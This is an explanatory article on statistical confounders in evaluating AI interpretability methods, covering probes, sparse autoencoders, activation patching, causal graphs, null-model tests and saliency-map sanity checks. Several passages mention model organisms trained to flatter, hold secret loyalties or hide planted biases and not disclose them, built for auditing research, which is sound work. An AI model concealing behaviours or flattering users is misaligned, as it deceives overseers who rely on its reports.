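# Confounders in the Evaluation of Interpretability Methods

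## What a successful interpretability result claims

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained neural network represents and how it reaches its outputs, by examining the network's internals as well as its behaviour. It is needed because, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. An interpretability method is a procedure that uses a network's internals to produce a claim about what the network represents or how it decides.

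A typical claim of success is that a tool found the agent's hidden rule. The agent is the trained system under study, such as a game-playing program or a language model, and the investigator is the person or program using the tool. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind of claim. They trained small language models to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden rule over ten listed attributes. Their investigator, itself a language model, saw ten of the agent's decisions and the output of one interpretability tool, then wrote down the rule it inferred. Another language model applied that rule to 90 further cases.

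If most of those 90 predictions are right, the tool may have found the rule, but the predictions could also be right for reasons that have little to do with the tool. The ten decisions alone may be enough to infer the rule, or the agent may state it when asked. The rule may depend on a single attribute. The agent may have learned it unusually well, or one training run may have happened to produce a network that is unusually easy to interpret. The 90 cases may also be so similar to the first ten that a wrong rule predicts them just as well as the right one.

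### How the methods work

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Most interpretability methods are ways of reading these activations.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a word is a noun. If the probe predicts well on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations encode that property in a form the probe can use.

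A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to approximate a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned set. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where h is the original activations, ĥ their reconstruction, z the feature strengths, and λ the weight of the penalty for activating features. A person or a language model then labels each feature based on the inputs that activate it most strongly.

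A language model's final step converts its last layer's activations into a score for every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer's activations, which shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. Earlier layers may store information in a different format from the last layer, so the logit lens can miss some of it.

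An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples, some as simple as asking whether the activations came from a positive film review.

Attribution scores each part of an input by its influence on a chosen output, often by calculating how much a small change to that part would change the output. The same calculation can score parts of a hidden layer instead. *Understanding RL Vision* used it on an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game where a character dodges hazards to reach a coin, and produced pictures showing which obstacles and enemies lowered the agent's estimate of its chances of success.

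Activation patching intervenes in a network's computation. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal value from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run's output moves towards the first's.

### Present, used, or new to the investigator

Researchers can measure one thing with these methods and claim another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this an "estimand/claim mismatch", where the estimand is the quantity an evaluation estimates. In its example, researchers decode a concept with a probe and report this as evidence that the network computes with that concept. Researchers tend to conflate three claims in particular: that information is present in the network, that the network uses it, and that an investigator learns something new from the tool.

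Presence is the easiest claim to establish. It requires a probe or other readout that succeeds on held-out examples, and a control for what the probe could have learned by itself. One control that Barez and colleagues describe is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. Another is to repeat the whole analysis on an untrained network with random weights.

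Showing that a network uses information requires an intervention, because a network can carry information that no later step uses. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned an image network to count squares and rectangles until it made no errors, then ran it on a picture of two objects and a copy with one object removed. In the middle layers, they took the activations at the site of an object present in both pictures and copied them from one run into the other. The answer switched to the count for the picture the activations came from, even though probes at such sites recovered the total only poorly. In the final layers, probes recovered the total with over 90% accuracy, but patching the same sites changed nothing. Someone relying on the probes would have picked the wrong layers. The experiment covers one small network and 20 pairs of images, so the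 specific layers may not carry over to other settings, but one clear case is enough to show that decodable information is not necessarily used.

The gap also appears in language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a probe for true and false statements into SAE features and switched groups of them off. How closely a feature aligned with the probe's weights poorly predicted whether it drove the model's behaviour. Switching off features chosen by both their alignment and how they activate flipped the behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as when they were chosen by alignment alone.

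Interventions also have limits. *Understanding RL Vision* reports an edit to the CoinRun agent's weights that was meant to blind it to buzzsaws. Deaths by buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while the agent handled most other hazards about as well as before, which is good evidence that it used the feature the researchers identified. But when they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited agent, it died by buzzsaw in 32.20% of levels, so the agent evidently had other ways of detecting them. Similarly, if removing a piece of information changes nothing, the network may still have been using it, because a duplicate elsewhere may have replaced it.

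A tool's output can be correct but still be something anyone could have learned by talking to the agent. Testing for this requires a black-box baseline, in which an investigator gets the same inputs and outputs but no access to the internals. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) define privileged information as information accessible from a model's internal states but not by prompting it. They tested methods that, like activation oracles, put activations into words, on questions such as which currency a country uses. With one language model, the best of these methods answered 64% correctly, and so did the same model given only the input text. With another model, the text-only version scored higher, 68% to 61%. Such a test cannot show that the tool reads anything beyond the input. *Building Better Activation Oracles*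 (2026) describes the shortcut involved, in which an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text.

Zhong and colleagues put the third claim in mathematical form. Let D be the record of questions put to the agent and its answers, V any explanation it offers, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the agent's decision on it. The best accuracy anyone could reach with the tool exceeds the best accuracy without it by at most

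√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I, the conditional mutual information, measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If the agent explains its rule fully and honestly, that quantity is zero and no tool can add anything, however faithful its picture of the internals. Zhong and colleagues call the resulting error the elicitation confounder: crediting a tool with what better questioning would have produced.

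The bound applies to an ideal predictor, though, and real investigators fall short of that. A tool might help an investigator merely by presenting known facts more clearly. However, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found tools that surfaced accurate evidence when tested alone but did not help the investigator who had access to them. A claim of practical value therefore requires comparing how the same investigator performs with and without the tool, under the same budget.

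### Four suspects

Researchers can choose the right test for their claim and still credit the method with something that comes from the agent or its training. Four factors come up often. Strictly, a factor is a confounder only if it affects both which method or condition the researchers used and the success they measured. Whether it does depends on how they set up the comparison, and researchers usually check this with causal diagrams.

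Competence is how well the agent performs. An agent that has only half learned its rule gives any tool less to find, so the same tool can do better on a more competent agent. There is some evidence for this in language models. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that the logit lens did better on models with stronger general abilities. Competence always has to be judged on a specific test, because an agent can do well on one and badly on another. One CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision* completed 99.96% of the levels it had trained on but only 62% of new ones.

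The training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two loaves from one recipe can come out differently, and a baker who judges a new flour by a single loaf may be judging the loaf. Huang and Chang's counting network was one network from one training run; another seed might have moved the effects to other layers. (CoinRun also generates each of its levels from a seed. That number fixes the layout of the level and has no bearing on the agent's initial weights.)

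Environment difficulty is how hard the agent's task is. Researchers who test an interpretability method on an easy task will probably succeed, and would have succeeded without the method. CoinRun's levels "vary widely in difficulty", according to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game. For a hidden rule, difficulty means complexity. The simplest rules that Zhong and colleagues used have one decision point and the most complex have fifteen, so two papers that both report "recovering the agent's rule" could be describing very different achievements.

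Data coverage is the range of situations in the agent's training data, or in the data used to test the method. Narrow coverage can make it impossible to tell from an agent's behaviour which goal it is pursuing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they placed it elsewhere, the agent mostly ignored it and ran to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" predict identical behaviour on the training levels, so a tool that reported the wrong goal would pass every check an investigator ran there. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. The agent that ran to the end could also have been heading for the tall wall there rather than simply going right, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments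 to favour one explanation over the other.

### Why researchers plant behaviours in models

This scoring requires knowing the right answer, which nobody knows for an ordinary network. Investigators can't infer it from what the designers intended, because the network may have learned something else. For example, the CoinRun agent's designers rewarded it for collecting coins, but it learned to run to the right. Investigators also can't simply trust a language model's account of its own reasoning, which may be fluent but false.

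Researchers therefore make their own test cases, called model organisms after the species, such as fruit flies, that biologists study as stand-ins for others. A model organism is a model deliberately trained to have a known behaviour, so that researchers can test which methods find it. Zhong and colleagues made 720 of them, each with a rule whose attributes and thresholds they knew exactly. They trained the rule into the weights because a tool could have simply read a written instruction. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models with 14 behaviours between them, including flattery and secret political loyalties, and trained the models further not to disclose these behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on models that play the word game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. Since the word does not appear in the prompt, an oracle that names it must have done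 more than reconstruct the text.

A planted behaviour is still artificial. Wang and colleagues argue that a sound model organism should show its behaviour reliably, keep the general abilities of the model it came from, and carry no obvious traces of the special training in its outputs or activations. Many organisms have been checked only for the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that how easily a tool can interpret an organism depends strongly on how its makers trained it.

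Zhong and colleagues defend the artificial setting by arguing that methods which struggle with simple planted rules are unlikely to cope with harder, natural ones. This is a reasonable inference from failure, but success on planted rules does not imply success on natural ones. The argument also assumes that planted models are easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a gentler recipe, and the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Some of its earlier failures may therefore have come from damage to the models.

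## How a confounder produces a false success

Suppose two groups each build a tool for recovering planted rules and test it on 100 agents of their own. Tool A recovers 78 rules and tool B recovers 51. The 27-point gap is about four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it, and A looks clearly better.

Sorting the agents by the complexity of their rules changes the picture. (The numbers are made up.)

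| | Easy rules | Hard rules | All agents | Easy and hard weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 78% | 60% |
| Tool B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 51% | 67.5% |

B does better than A on both easy and hard rules. A leads overall only because its makers tested it mostly on easy rules, which both tools recover more often than hard ones. More data in the same proportions would not have helped. With 10,000 agents per tool, A would still lead by 27 points, and the smaller standard error would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

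Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) describes a real example, a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones in which stone size was the confounder, as difficulty is here. Giving every patient the treatment with the better overall record would have led to worse results than giving everyone the other.

### What "A beats B" means

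The pooled percentages are correct, but they answer a question nobody asked. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, urge researchers to specify the estimand behind each claim. For a comparison of two methods, the usual way to write it uses potential outcomes. Let Yᵢᴬ be 1 if method A would recover the rule of agent i and 0 if it would not, and define Yᵢᴮ in the same way for B. The estimand is then

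E[Yᴬ] − E[Yᴮ],

where E is the average over a stated population of agents. Both averages cover the same agents. The pooled percentages instead compare A on one set of agents with B on another.

"Method A" also needs a precise meaning. In the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), Hernán and Robins point out that a patient might survive a heart transplant by one surgeon but die after one by another, so "the effect of a transplant" is ambiguous until someone specifies the surgeon. For an interpretability tool, the details to specify include the layer it reads, the investigator who uses it and the budget.

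An average can also hide differences between individual cases. Hernán and Robins give an example of 20 people in which a transplant saves six and kills six, so its average effect is zero. Similarly, two interpretability tools could have the same average score even though each recovers rules that the other misses.

Which tool wins can depend on the estimand. Suppose tool A scores 40, 60 and 20 on three agents, and tool B scores 30, 50 and 70 on the same agents. A wins on two of the three agents, but B has the higher average, 50 to 40. If one agent is drawn at random for A and another independently for B, A wins in only three of the nine possible pairings. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) faces this choice of estimand when scoring attacks that guess whether an example was in a model's training data. It compares different examples, because the same example's score cannot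 be observed both inside and outside the training set.

Interpretability researchers can usually run both tools on the same frozen network and observe both outcomes, which doctors can rarely do with a patient. Reading a network's activations doesn't change the network, although an investigator who has seen one tool's output may remember it when using the other. Confounding arises when researchers test the tools on different networks, for example when each group tests its own tool on its own agents.

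### Adjusting for difficulty

When the two tools have seen different mixes of agents, standardisation can put them on the same mix:

E[Yᵐ] = Σₗ E[Y | M = m, L = l] · Pr[L = l].

Here M is the method, L is the difficulty of the rule and Y is the observed success. The formula averages each method's success rates across the levels of difficulty, weighting each level by how common it is in the target population. The 200 agents in the example split evenly between easy and hard, so A gets 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% and B gets 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5%. A's apparent lead of 27 points was the sum of a true deficit of 7.5 points and a 34.5-point advantage from easier agents.

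The scores depend heavily on the mix of easy and hard rules in the target population. If 80% of the rules were easy, A would score 78% and B 84%. If 80% were hard, the scores would be 42% and 51%. B scores higher in any mix because it recovers a larger share of both easy and hard rules, but a result such as "tool A recovers 78% of rules" depends about as much on the mix as on the tool.

Calling this the "true deficit" assumes, though, that among agents with equally difficult rules, those that got A resemble those that got B in everything else that affects success. Hernán and Robins call this condition conditional exchangeability, and standardisation works only if it holds. If A's makers also had better-trained agents, then 60% is still too high. We can't tell from the table, because it doesn't show how B would have done on A's agents. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* makes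 the same point about variables that nobody thought to record. Because of this problem, researchers assign treatments at random when they can.

The adjusted result is also much less certain than the original one looked. Only 20 of A's agents had hard rules, and they represent all 100 hard cases, so each effectively counts five times. B's lead of 7.5 points has a standard error of about 6.5, so the adjustment is enough to dismiss A's lead but doesn't show that B is better.

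### The causal graph

Choosing which variables to adjust for requires assumptions about what causes what. Researchers draw these assumptions as a graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first affects the second. For an interpretability evaluation, a plausible graph has six variables: the training seed, data coverage, difficulty, competence, the method and measured success.

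The arrow from method to success is the effect under study. Four more arrows run into success:

- from difficulty, because a complicated rule takes more work to infer and write down;
- from competence, because a half-learned rule leaves less to find;
- from data coverage, because a wrong rule can pass a narrow test;
- from the seed, because two equally good networks may store the same rule in more and less readable ways.

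Difficulty, coverage and seed each have an arrow into competence too, since all three affect how well the agent learns.

Confounding depends on the arrows into method, which represent how researchers decide which tool to use on which agent. In the example, A's makers chose easy rules, so there is an arrow from difficulty to method. That creates a path from method back to difficulty and on to success. *Causal Inference* calls this a backdoor path, meaning a non-causal path that starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment, which here is the method. The path makes method and success correlated even if the tools are equally good. Comparing agents of equal difficulty blocks it, along with the longer path that runs from method through difficulty and competence to success.

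Adjusting for a set of variables removes confounding if the set blocks every backdoor path and contains nothing that the method affects. This general rule is called the backdoor criterion. If a coin flip decides which tool each agent gets, no arrows enter the method variable in the causal graph, so there are no backdoor paths to block.

The training seed usually doesn't influence which method a researcher uses, so differences between seeds add noise rather than confounding. The seed becomes a confounder if a researcher trains several networks and reports each method's result on the network where it performs best.

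### Why competence can be a confounder or a mediator

Whether to adjust for an agent's competence depends on the question. If researchers use tool A only on their best-trained agents, competence affects both which tool is used on an agent and how well any tool works on that agent. Competence is then a confounder in a comparison of A with B, and failing to adjust for it makes A look better than it is.

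Suppose a researcher wants to know whether broader training data makes agents easier to interpret. Broader data makes agents more competent, and their competence makes the tool succeed more often. Competence is then a mediator, a step on the causal path from the data to the tool's success, so comparing only equally competent agents removes part of the effect the researcher set out to measure.

*The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in western Kenya, handles the same structure by fitting a separate model for each question. Similarly, a researcher estimating the effect of competence should adjust for data coverage, but one estimating the effect of data coverage should not adjust for competence. A single regression that includes both variables does not give the total effect of each, although researchers often interpret it that way.

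The mistake can reverse an effect as well as shrink it. Suppose broader data raises competence by 10 points, and each point of competence adds 2 points to a tool's success rate. Suppose broader data also makes the agent's internals messier, which lowers the success rate by 15 points. The total effect is 20 − 15 = +5 points. Adjusting for competence leaves −15, and the researcher reports that broad training data makes agents harder to interpret. *Not always towards the null* is about this type of error, known as overadjustment bias, which does not always pull an estimate towards zero. The −15 is a correct estimate of something narrower, the effect broader data would have if competence stayed fixed.

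Harder rules tend to produce both less competent agents and lower recovery scores, which makes the effect of competence hard to isolate. The *Pando* models that Wang and colleagues retrained avoid much of this problem because each kept the rule of its original, so any fixed penalty for a complicated rule cancels out when the two versions are compared. For the logit lens, changes in ability and naturalness scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how much its accuracy changed. The link is still correlational, as Wang and colleagues say, because retraining may have altered something else that affects both the scores and the accuracy.

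### Studying only the agents that succeeded

Testing a tool only on agents that learned their task can create associations that did not exist in the full set of agents. This filter seems sensible because an agent that failed to learn has no rule to find.

Suppose half of all agents have broad training data and half have a good seed, independently of each other, and an agent learns its task if it has at least one of the two. A tool recovers the rule from 80% of agents with a good seed and 40% of agents with a bad one, whatever their data. Across all agents, the tool therefore succeeds 60% of the time whether the data is broad or narrow.

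Then the researcher drops the agents that failed. All the surviving agents with narrow data have good seeds, because those with bad seeds failed, so the tool succeeds on 80% of them. The surviving agents with broad data are still evenly split between good and bad seeds, so the tool succeeds on 60% of them. Narrow data now appears to make agents more interpretable, although it has no such effect.

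Competence is a collider here, a variable that two others both affect. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) uses "collider bias" for the distortion caused by adjusting for a collider or by keeping only cases with certain values of it. According to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, the size and direction of this bias are often hard to guess. A regression that adjusts for competence can have the same bias, even if the researcher discards no agents.

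Wang and colleagues applied this type of filter to medical models they had trained to give biased answers, auditing only the 163 that showed the planted bias reliably enough. Among models with a planted racial bias, a tool that reads activations recovered more of the bias from those with better medical accuracy (a correlation of +0.49). Among models with a planted gender bias, it recovered less from those with better chat quality (−0.40). These correlations describe models that passed the filter and may not hold for models in general.

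The filter does less harm when researchers are comparing tools. If they select the agents before running any tool, and then run every tool on every agent, the comparison is fair for agents of that kind. It is unfair if they drop agents because a favoured tool failed on them.

Agents can also be missing for only one of the tools. Standardisation requires positivity, meaning that every method must have some chance of being used in every kind of case that occurs in the target population (Pr[M = m | L = l] > 0). If A's makers had tested only easy rules, the formula would require A's success rate on hard rules, but there would be no data on it. Regression software would still give an estimate by extrapolating from the easy rules. A's makers would need to either limit their claim to easy rules or defend the extrapolation.

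Unlike exchangeability, positivity is easy to check by counting the agents in each cell of the table. Some cells are empty because of what the method requires. For example, a tool that depends on an SAE can only run on models for which somebody has trained one.

### Noise, effect modification and measurement error

Other problems can also make a method look better or worse than it is, and they need different treatment.

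Noise is variation that averages out over repeated runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran AI agents in 432 combinations of task and set-up, five times each, and found that about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of the same combination. Interpretability studies now often use AI agents as investigators too, so a single run with each tool could easily rank the wrong tool first. Repeating the runs fixes that problem but doesn't remove confounding, as the example of the imaginary 10,000 agents showed.

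Effect modification, where a method's benefit differs between kinds of agent, is a fact about the method rather than a bias. Wang and colleagues gave an auditing agent three tools that use a model's internals. All three helped it find the planted racial bias, but one, which steers the model towards honesty, lowered the auditor's score on the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Szablewski and colleagues found that switching the base model sometimes changed which training methods produced the most interpretable organisms.

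Some changes of setting matter less. Zhong and colleagues planted rules about buying cars, choosing films and deciding on policies, and the ranking of tools was much the same in all three. Their best tool scored 80.6%, 77.0% and 81.4%, against 74.4%, 73.6% and 76.8% for an investigator who saw only the agent's decisions. When effects do differ, a correct average can still mislead someone whose agents are all of one kind.

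Measurement error arises when the recorded score differs from the real success. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that designs experiments to work out what the parts of a network do, then graded its explanations against those of human experts on six tasks. The agent looked competitive with the experts, but they also found serious limits in this way of grading. For instance, a correct answer can lose marks if the expert's explanation is incomplete.

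Errors that favour one method bias the comparison, while those that affect every method equally mostly make real differences harder to detect. Suppose two tools each succeed half the time, but the judge wrongly passes 10% of one tool's failures and 30% of the other's, perhaps because the second tool writes more fluently. The recorded scores are then 55% and 65%, and running both tools on the same agents would not remove the gap.

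### What published papers disclose

Readers can check for these problems only if a paper states its assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined how often papers state their identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for the evidence to determine the causal quantity in the claim. One such assumption in activation patching is that the patch does not activate a normally dormant parallel circuit.

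They chose ten papers on circuits and patching, SAEs, probing, and causal abstraction (which matches parts of a network to the variables of a simpler causal model). One coder graded each paper on four points:

| What the coder looked for | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Type of claim in the abstract | 0 explicitly causal with a basis for identification, 2 explicitly causal without one, 8 implicitly causal, 0 association only |
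| Identification assumptions in the main text | 0 with a dedicated section, 6 with partial discussion, 4 with nothing explicit |
| Attempt to test the claim | 0 with a falsifiability test, 3 with a sensitivity analysis only, 7 with neither |
| Validation metric used in place of stated assumptions | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

The last row is the most useful. A validation metric might be how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, or how much the output changes after an edit. Lin and Liu object that papers present a good score on such a metric as proof of the cause. The two papers that distinguished the score from proof of the cause both aimed to expose weaknesses in existing methods. In one of them, patching what seemed to be the right direction in a network's activations produced the expected change in behaviour, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it.

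The audit has limits, most of which Lin and Liu acknowledge. They picked the ten papers by hand, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field. They also ran a larger check in which two people coded 30 papers, and none received credit for a dedicated section on assumptions. Lin and Liu treat this zero as their most robust finding. But the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether a paper has such a section, so the result adds little evidence.

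The coders also disagreed a good deal. On a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.26 on whether papers disclosed assumptions and 0.43 on whether papers used a metric in place of those assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers made that substitution, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

A pilot study by Joshi and colleagues also supports this. They used language models to code 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about 53% had wording that could suggest a stronger causal conclusion than the method supports, or 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are excluded. They stress that they measured wording and that the underlying results may be sound. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that interpretability papers often leave their causal assumptions unstated. Neither study shows how often this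 leads to a wrong conclusion.

An engineer who reports that tool A beats tool B has made a causal claim about the tools, whatever words the report uses. Lin and Liu therefore concede too much when they answer the objection that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need this apparatus. They say that their proposed rule applies only to papers that use causal language.

The proposal also lists no assumptions about which agents researchers test. The assumptions that Lin and Liu list for each method mainly concern what happens inside one network, such as whether a circuit is complete or whether a feature can be split further. Researchers could disclose every assumption on the list and still have tested their method only on easy cases.

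### Do interventions solve the problem?

Researchers who use activation patching might object that confounding is a problem only for observational studies, and that their own interventions distinguish causes from correlates.

Overwriting a network's activations largely removes confounding within that network. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model that refuses some requests. Its activations at some layer may predict refusal only because an earlier layer encodes another concept that affects both the activations and refusal. Overwriting the later activations removes the earlier layer's influence on them, so if the refusal rate then changes, the edit caused the change. This supports the claim that editing those activations changes refusal in this network, on average, over the prompts tested. It does not show that they are the only mechanism for refusal, because other parts of the network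 may be able to produce the same behaviour.

But the treatment in "A beats B" is the choice of method, and intervening on the value of an activation, as that experiment does, doesn't randomise that choice. Suppose that A and B are both patching methods, and that a flawless intervention confirmed every rule in the table that either method recovered. All 78 of A's successes and all 51 of B's would then be real, but A would still lead by 27 points because its makers tested it on easier agents.

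The objection does hold for more modest claims. If a paper claims that a particular component does a particular job in a particular network, it is not comparing methods across agents, so the way researchers matched methods to agents cannot confound the claim. Huang and Chang's patching results on their counting network are an example. The objection no longer holds when a paper moves from "we found the circuit in this network" to "our method finds circuits". The second claim covers networks nobody has tested yet, and the evidence for it depends on how many networks the researchers tried, how they chose them, and what other methods would have found in the same ones.

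## Tests on networks that have learned nothing

If an interpretability method gives a convincing explanation of a network that has learned nothing, its convincing explanations of trained networks deserve less trust. Researchers check for this by running the whole analysis on a null model, a system they know lacks the mechanism they are looking for.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a neuroscience version of this check. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that apparently responded to emotional situations. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

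### The experiment step by step

Suppose a researcher has trained a probe that reads from a language model's activations whether a film review is positive. The null-model experiment has four steps:

1. Keep the architecture, meaning the number of layers, their sizes and the connections between them.
2. Replace the trained weights with random numbers.
3. Run the identical pipeline, with the same reviews, the same layer, a new probe trained in the same way, and the same scoring.
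4. Repeat with fresh random weights, and compare the trained network's score with the spread of scores from the random ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the last step into a significance test. If B is the number of random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, a trained network that beats them all gets p = 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.01.

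Networks with random weights can score surprisingly well on interpretability tests. The paper's first demonstration passes 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. Some directions in the activations correlated with the sentiment of the review at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. The correlations come from running many tests without correcting for their number, as in the salmon study. The omission was deliberate, and a standard correction would probably remove them. The probe, by contrast, succeeds because random layers scramble their input without destroying it. The activations still carry information about which words the review contains, so a probe can learn that "awful" predicts a negative review.

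The full test, with 100 random networks per task, changed the reading of three probing results:

- For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers stayed significantly above the random networks.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, the test used a small model called Pythia-160m and randomised everything except its embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. After random layers this fell to about 38%, while the trained layers preserved more of it, and by the last layers the difference was highly significant.

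BERT's early layers do contain some grammatical information. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the embeddings, and both trained and random layers preserve it. The test therefore undermines the use of a probe's accuracy, compared only with guessing, as evidence that the network computed something.

### Which null tests which claim

Random weights are one choice among several, and each choice tests a different claim.

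| What the researcher randomises | Claim under test |
|---|---|
| All weights | The result comes from training, and the architecture and input alone would not produce it |
| All weights except the embeddings | Later layers add something to what the embeddings already contain |
| One block of layers | That block matters |
| The labels the network trains on | The explanation reflects the link between inputs and labels |
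| The labels the probe trains on | The probe reads a property from the activations and has not just memorised answers |
| An SAE's feature directions | The SAE has learned directions that are better than random ones |
| Nothing, but the network is a partly trained checkpoint | The result appears along with the ability it is supposed to explain |

A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training. If a tool finds an "addition circuit" in a checkpoint that cannot yet add, the circuit is at best an incomplete explanation of how the finished network adds.

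### Saliency maps

The best-known early use of these tests was on saliency maps, which are attribution scores drawn as pictures. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of image classifiers, either cumulatively from the output layer backwards or in one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained a new network on shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95% of them but did no better than chance on new images, so an explanation of how images relate to their true labels should have changed.

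The basic attribution calculation passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. This variant discards negative values during the calculation and produces cleaner pictures. Its maps barely changed when the weights became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a network.

The result also depends on how researchers measure similarity. For a method called integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. But the signs of the scores, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the classification, became unrelated to the originals almost immediately, which someone judging by eye would have missed.

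Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images could explain the failures. A standard picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A random network's map may highlight the digit because nothing else is there, and the trained network's map should highlight it too. The two maps would then match even if the method worked. This is a case of environment difficulty, because the task is so easy that a correct map and an uninformative one look the same.

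One study used tasks where saliency maps for trained and random networks ought to differ. One task paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, in a single picture. A network was fine-tuned to name the object from one group of categories and ignore the other. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the fine-tuned network, but both halves of the picture for a random network.

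Yona and Greenfeld describe the original problem as confounding by the task. Since Adebayo and colleagues compared trained and random networks on the same images, it seems closer to effect modification, with training changing the maps a lot on some tasks and little on others. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists mainly of example maps, which readers must judge by eye. It is enough to show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. But it doesn't show that the method is useful for debugging an ordinary image classifier, where Adebayo and colleagues found almost no such response. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, even when done carefully, may be too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

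### What a probe can learn by itself

The random-label control for probes comes from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. There is no grammar in such a task, and a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

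selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the larger one could have reached nearly the same score by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed its accuracy on real tags (97.2%). On a harder task, identifying which word each word depends on grammatically, the 1,000-unit probe did slightly better with random answers (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

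Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but they were less selective on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, which helps a probe memorise.

This explanation also reveals a weakness in selectivity as a measure. It relies on the assumption that only the probe can solve the control task, but activations that clearly identify each word make the random tags easier to memorise. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on the random tags, which made it the least selective of the probes compared, although a separate test had suggested the opposite. Low selectivity may therefore reflect the activations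 as well as the probe.

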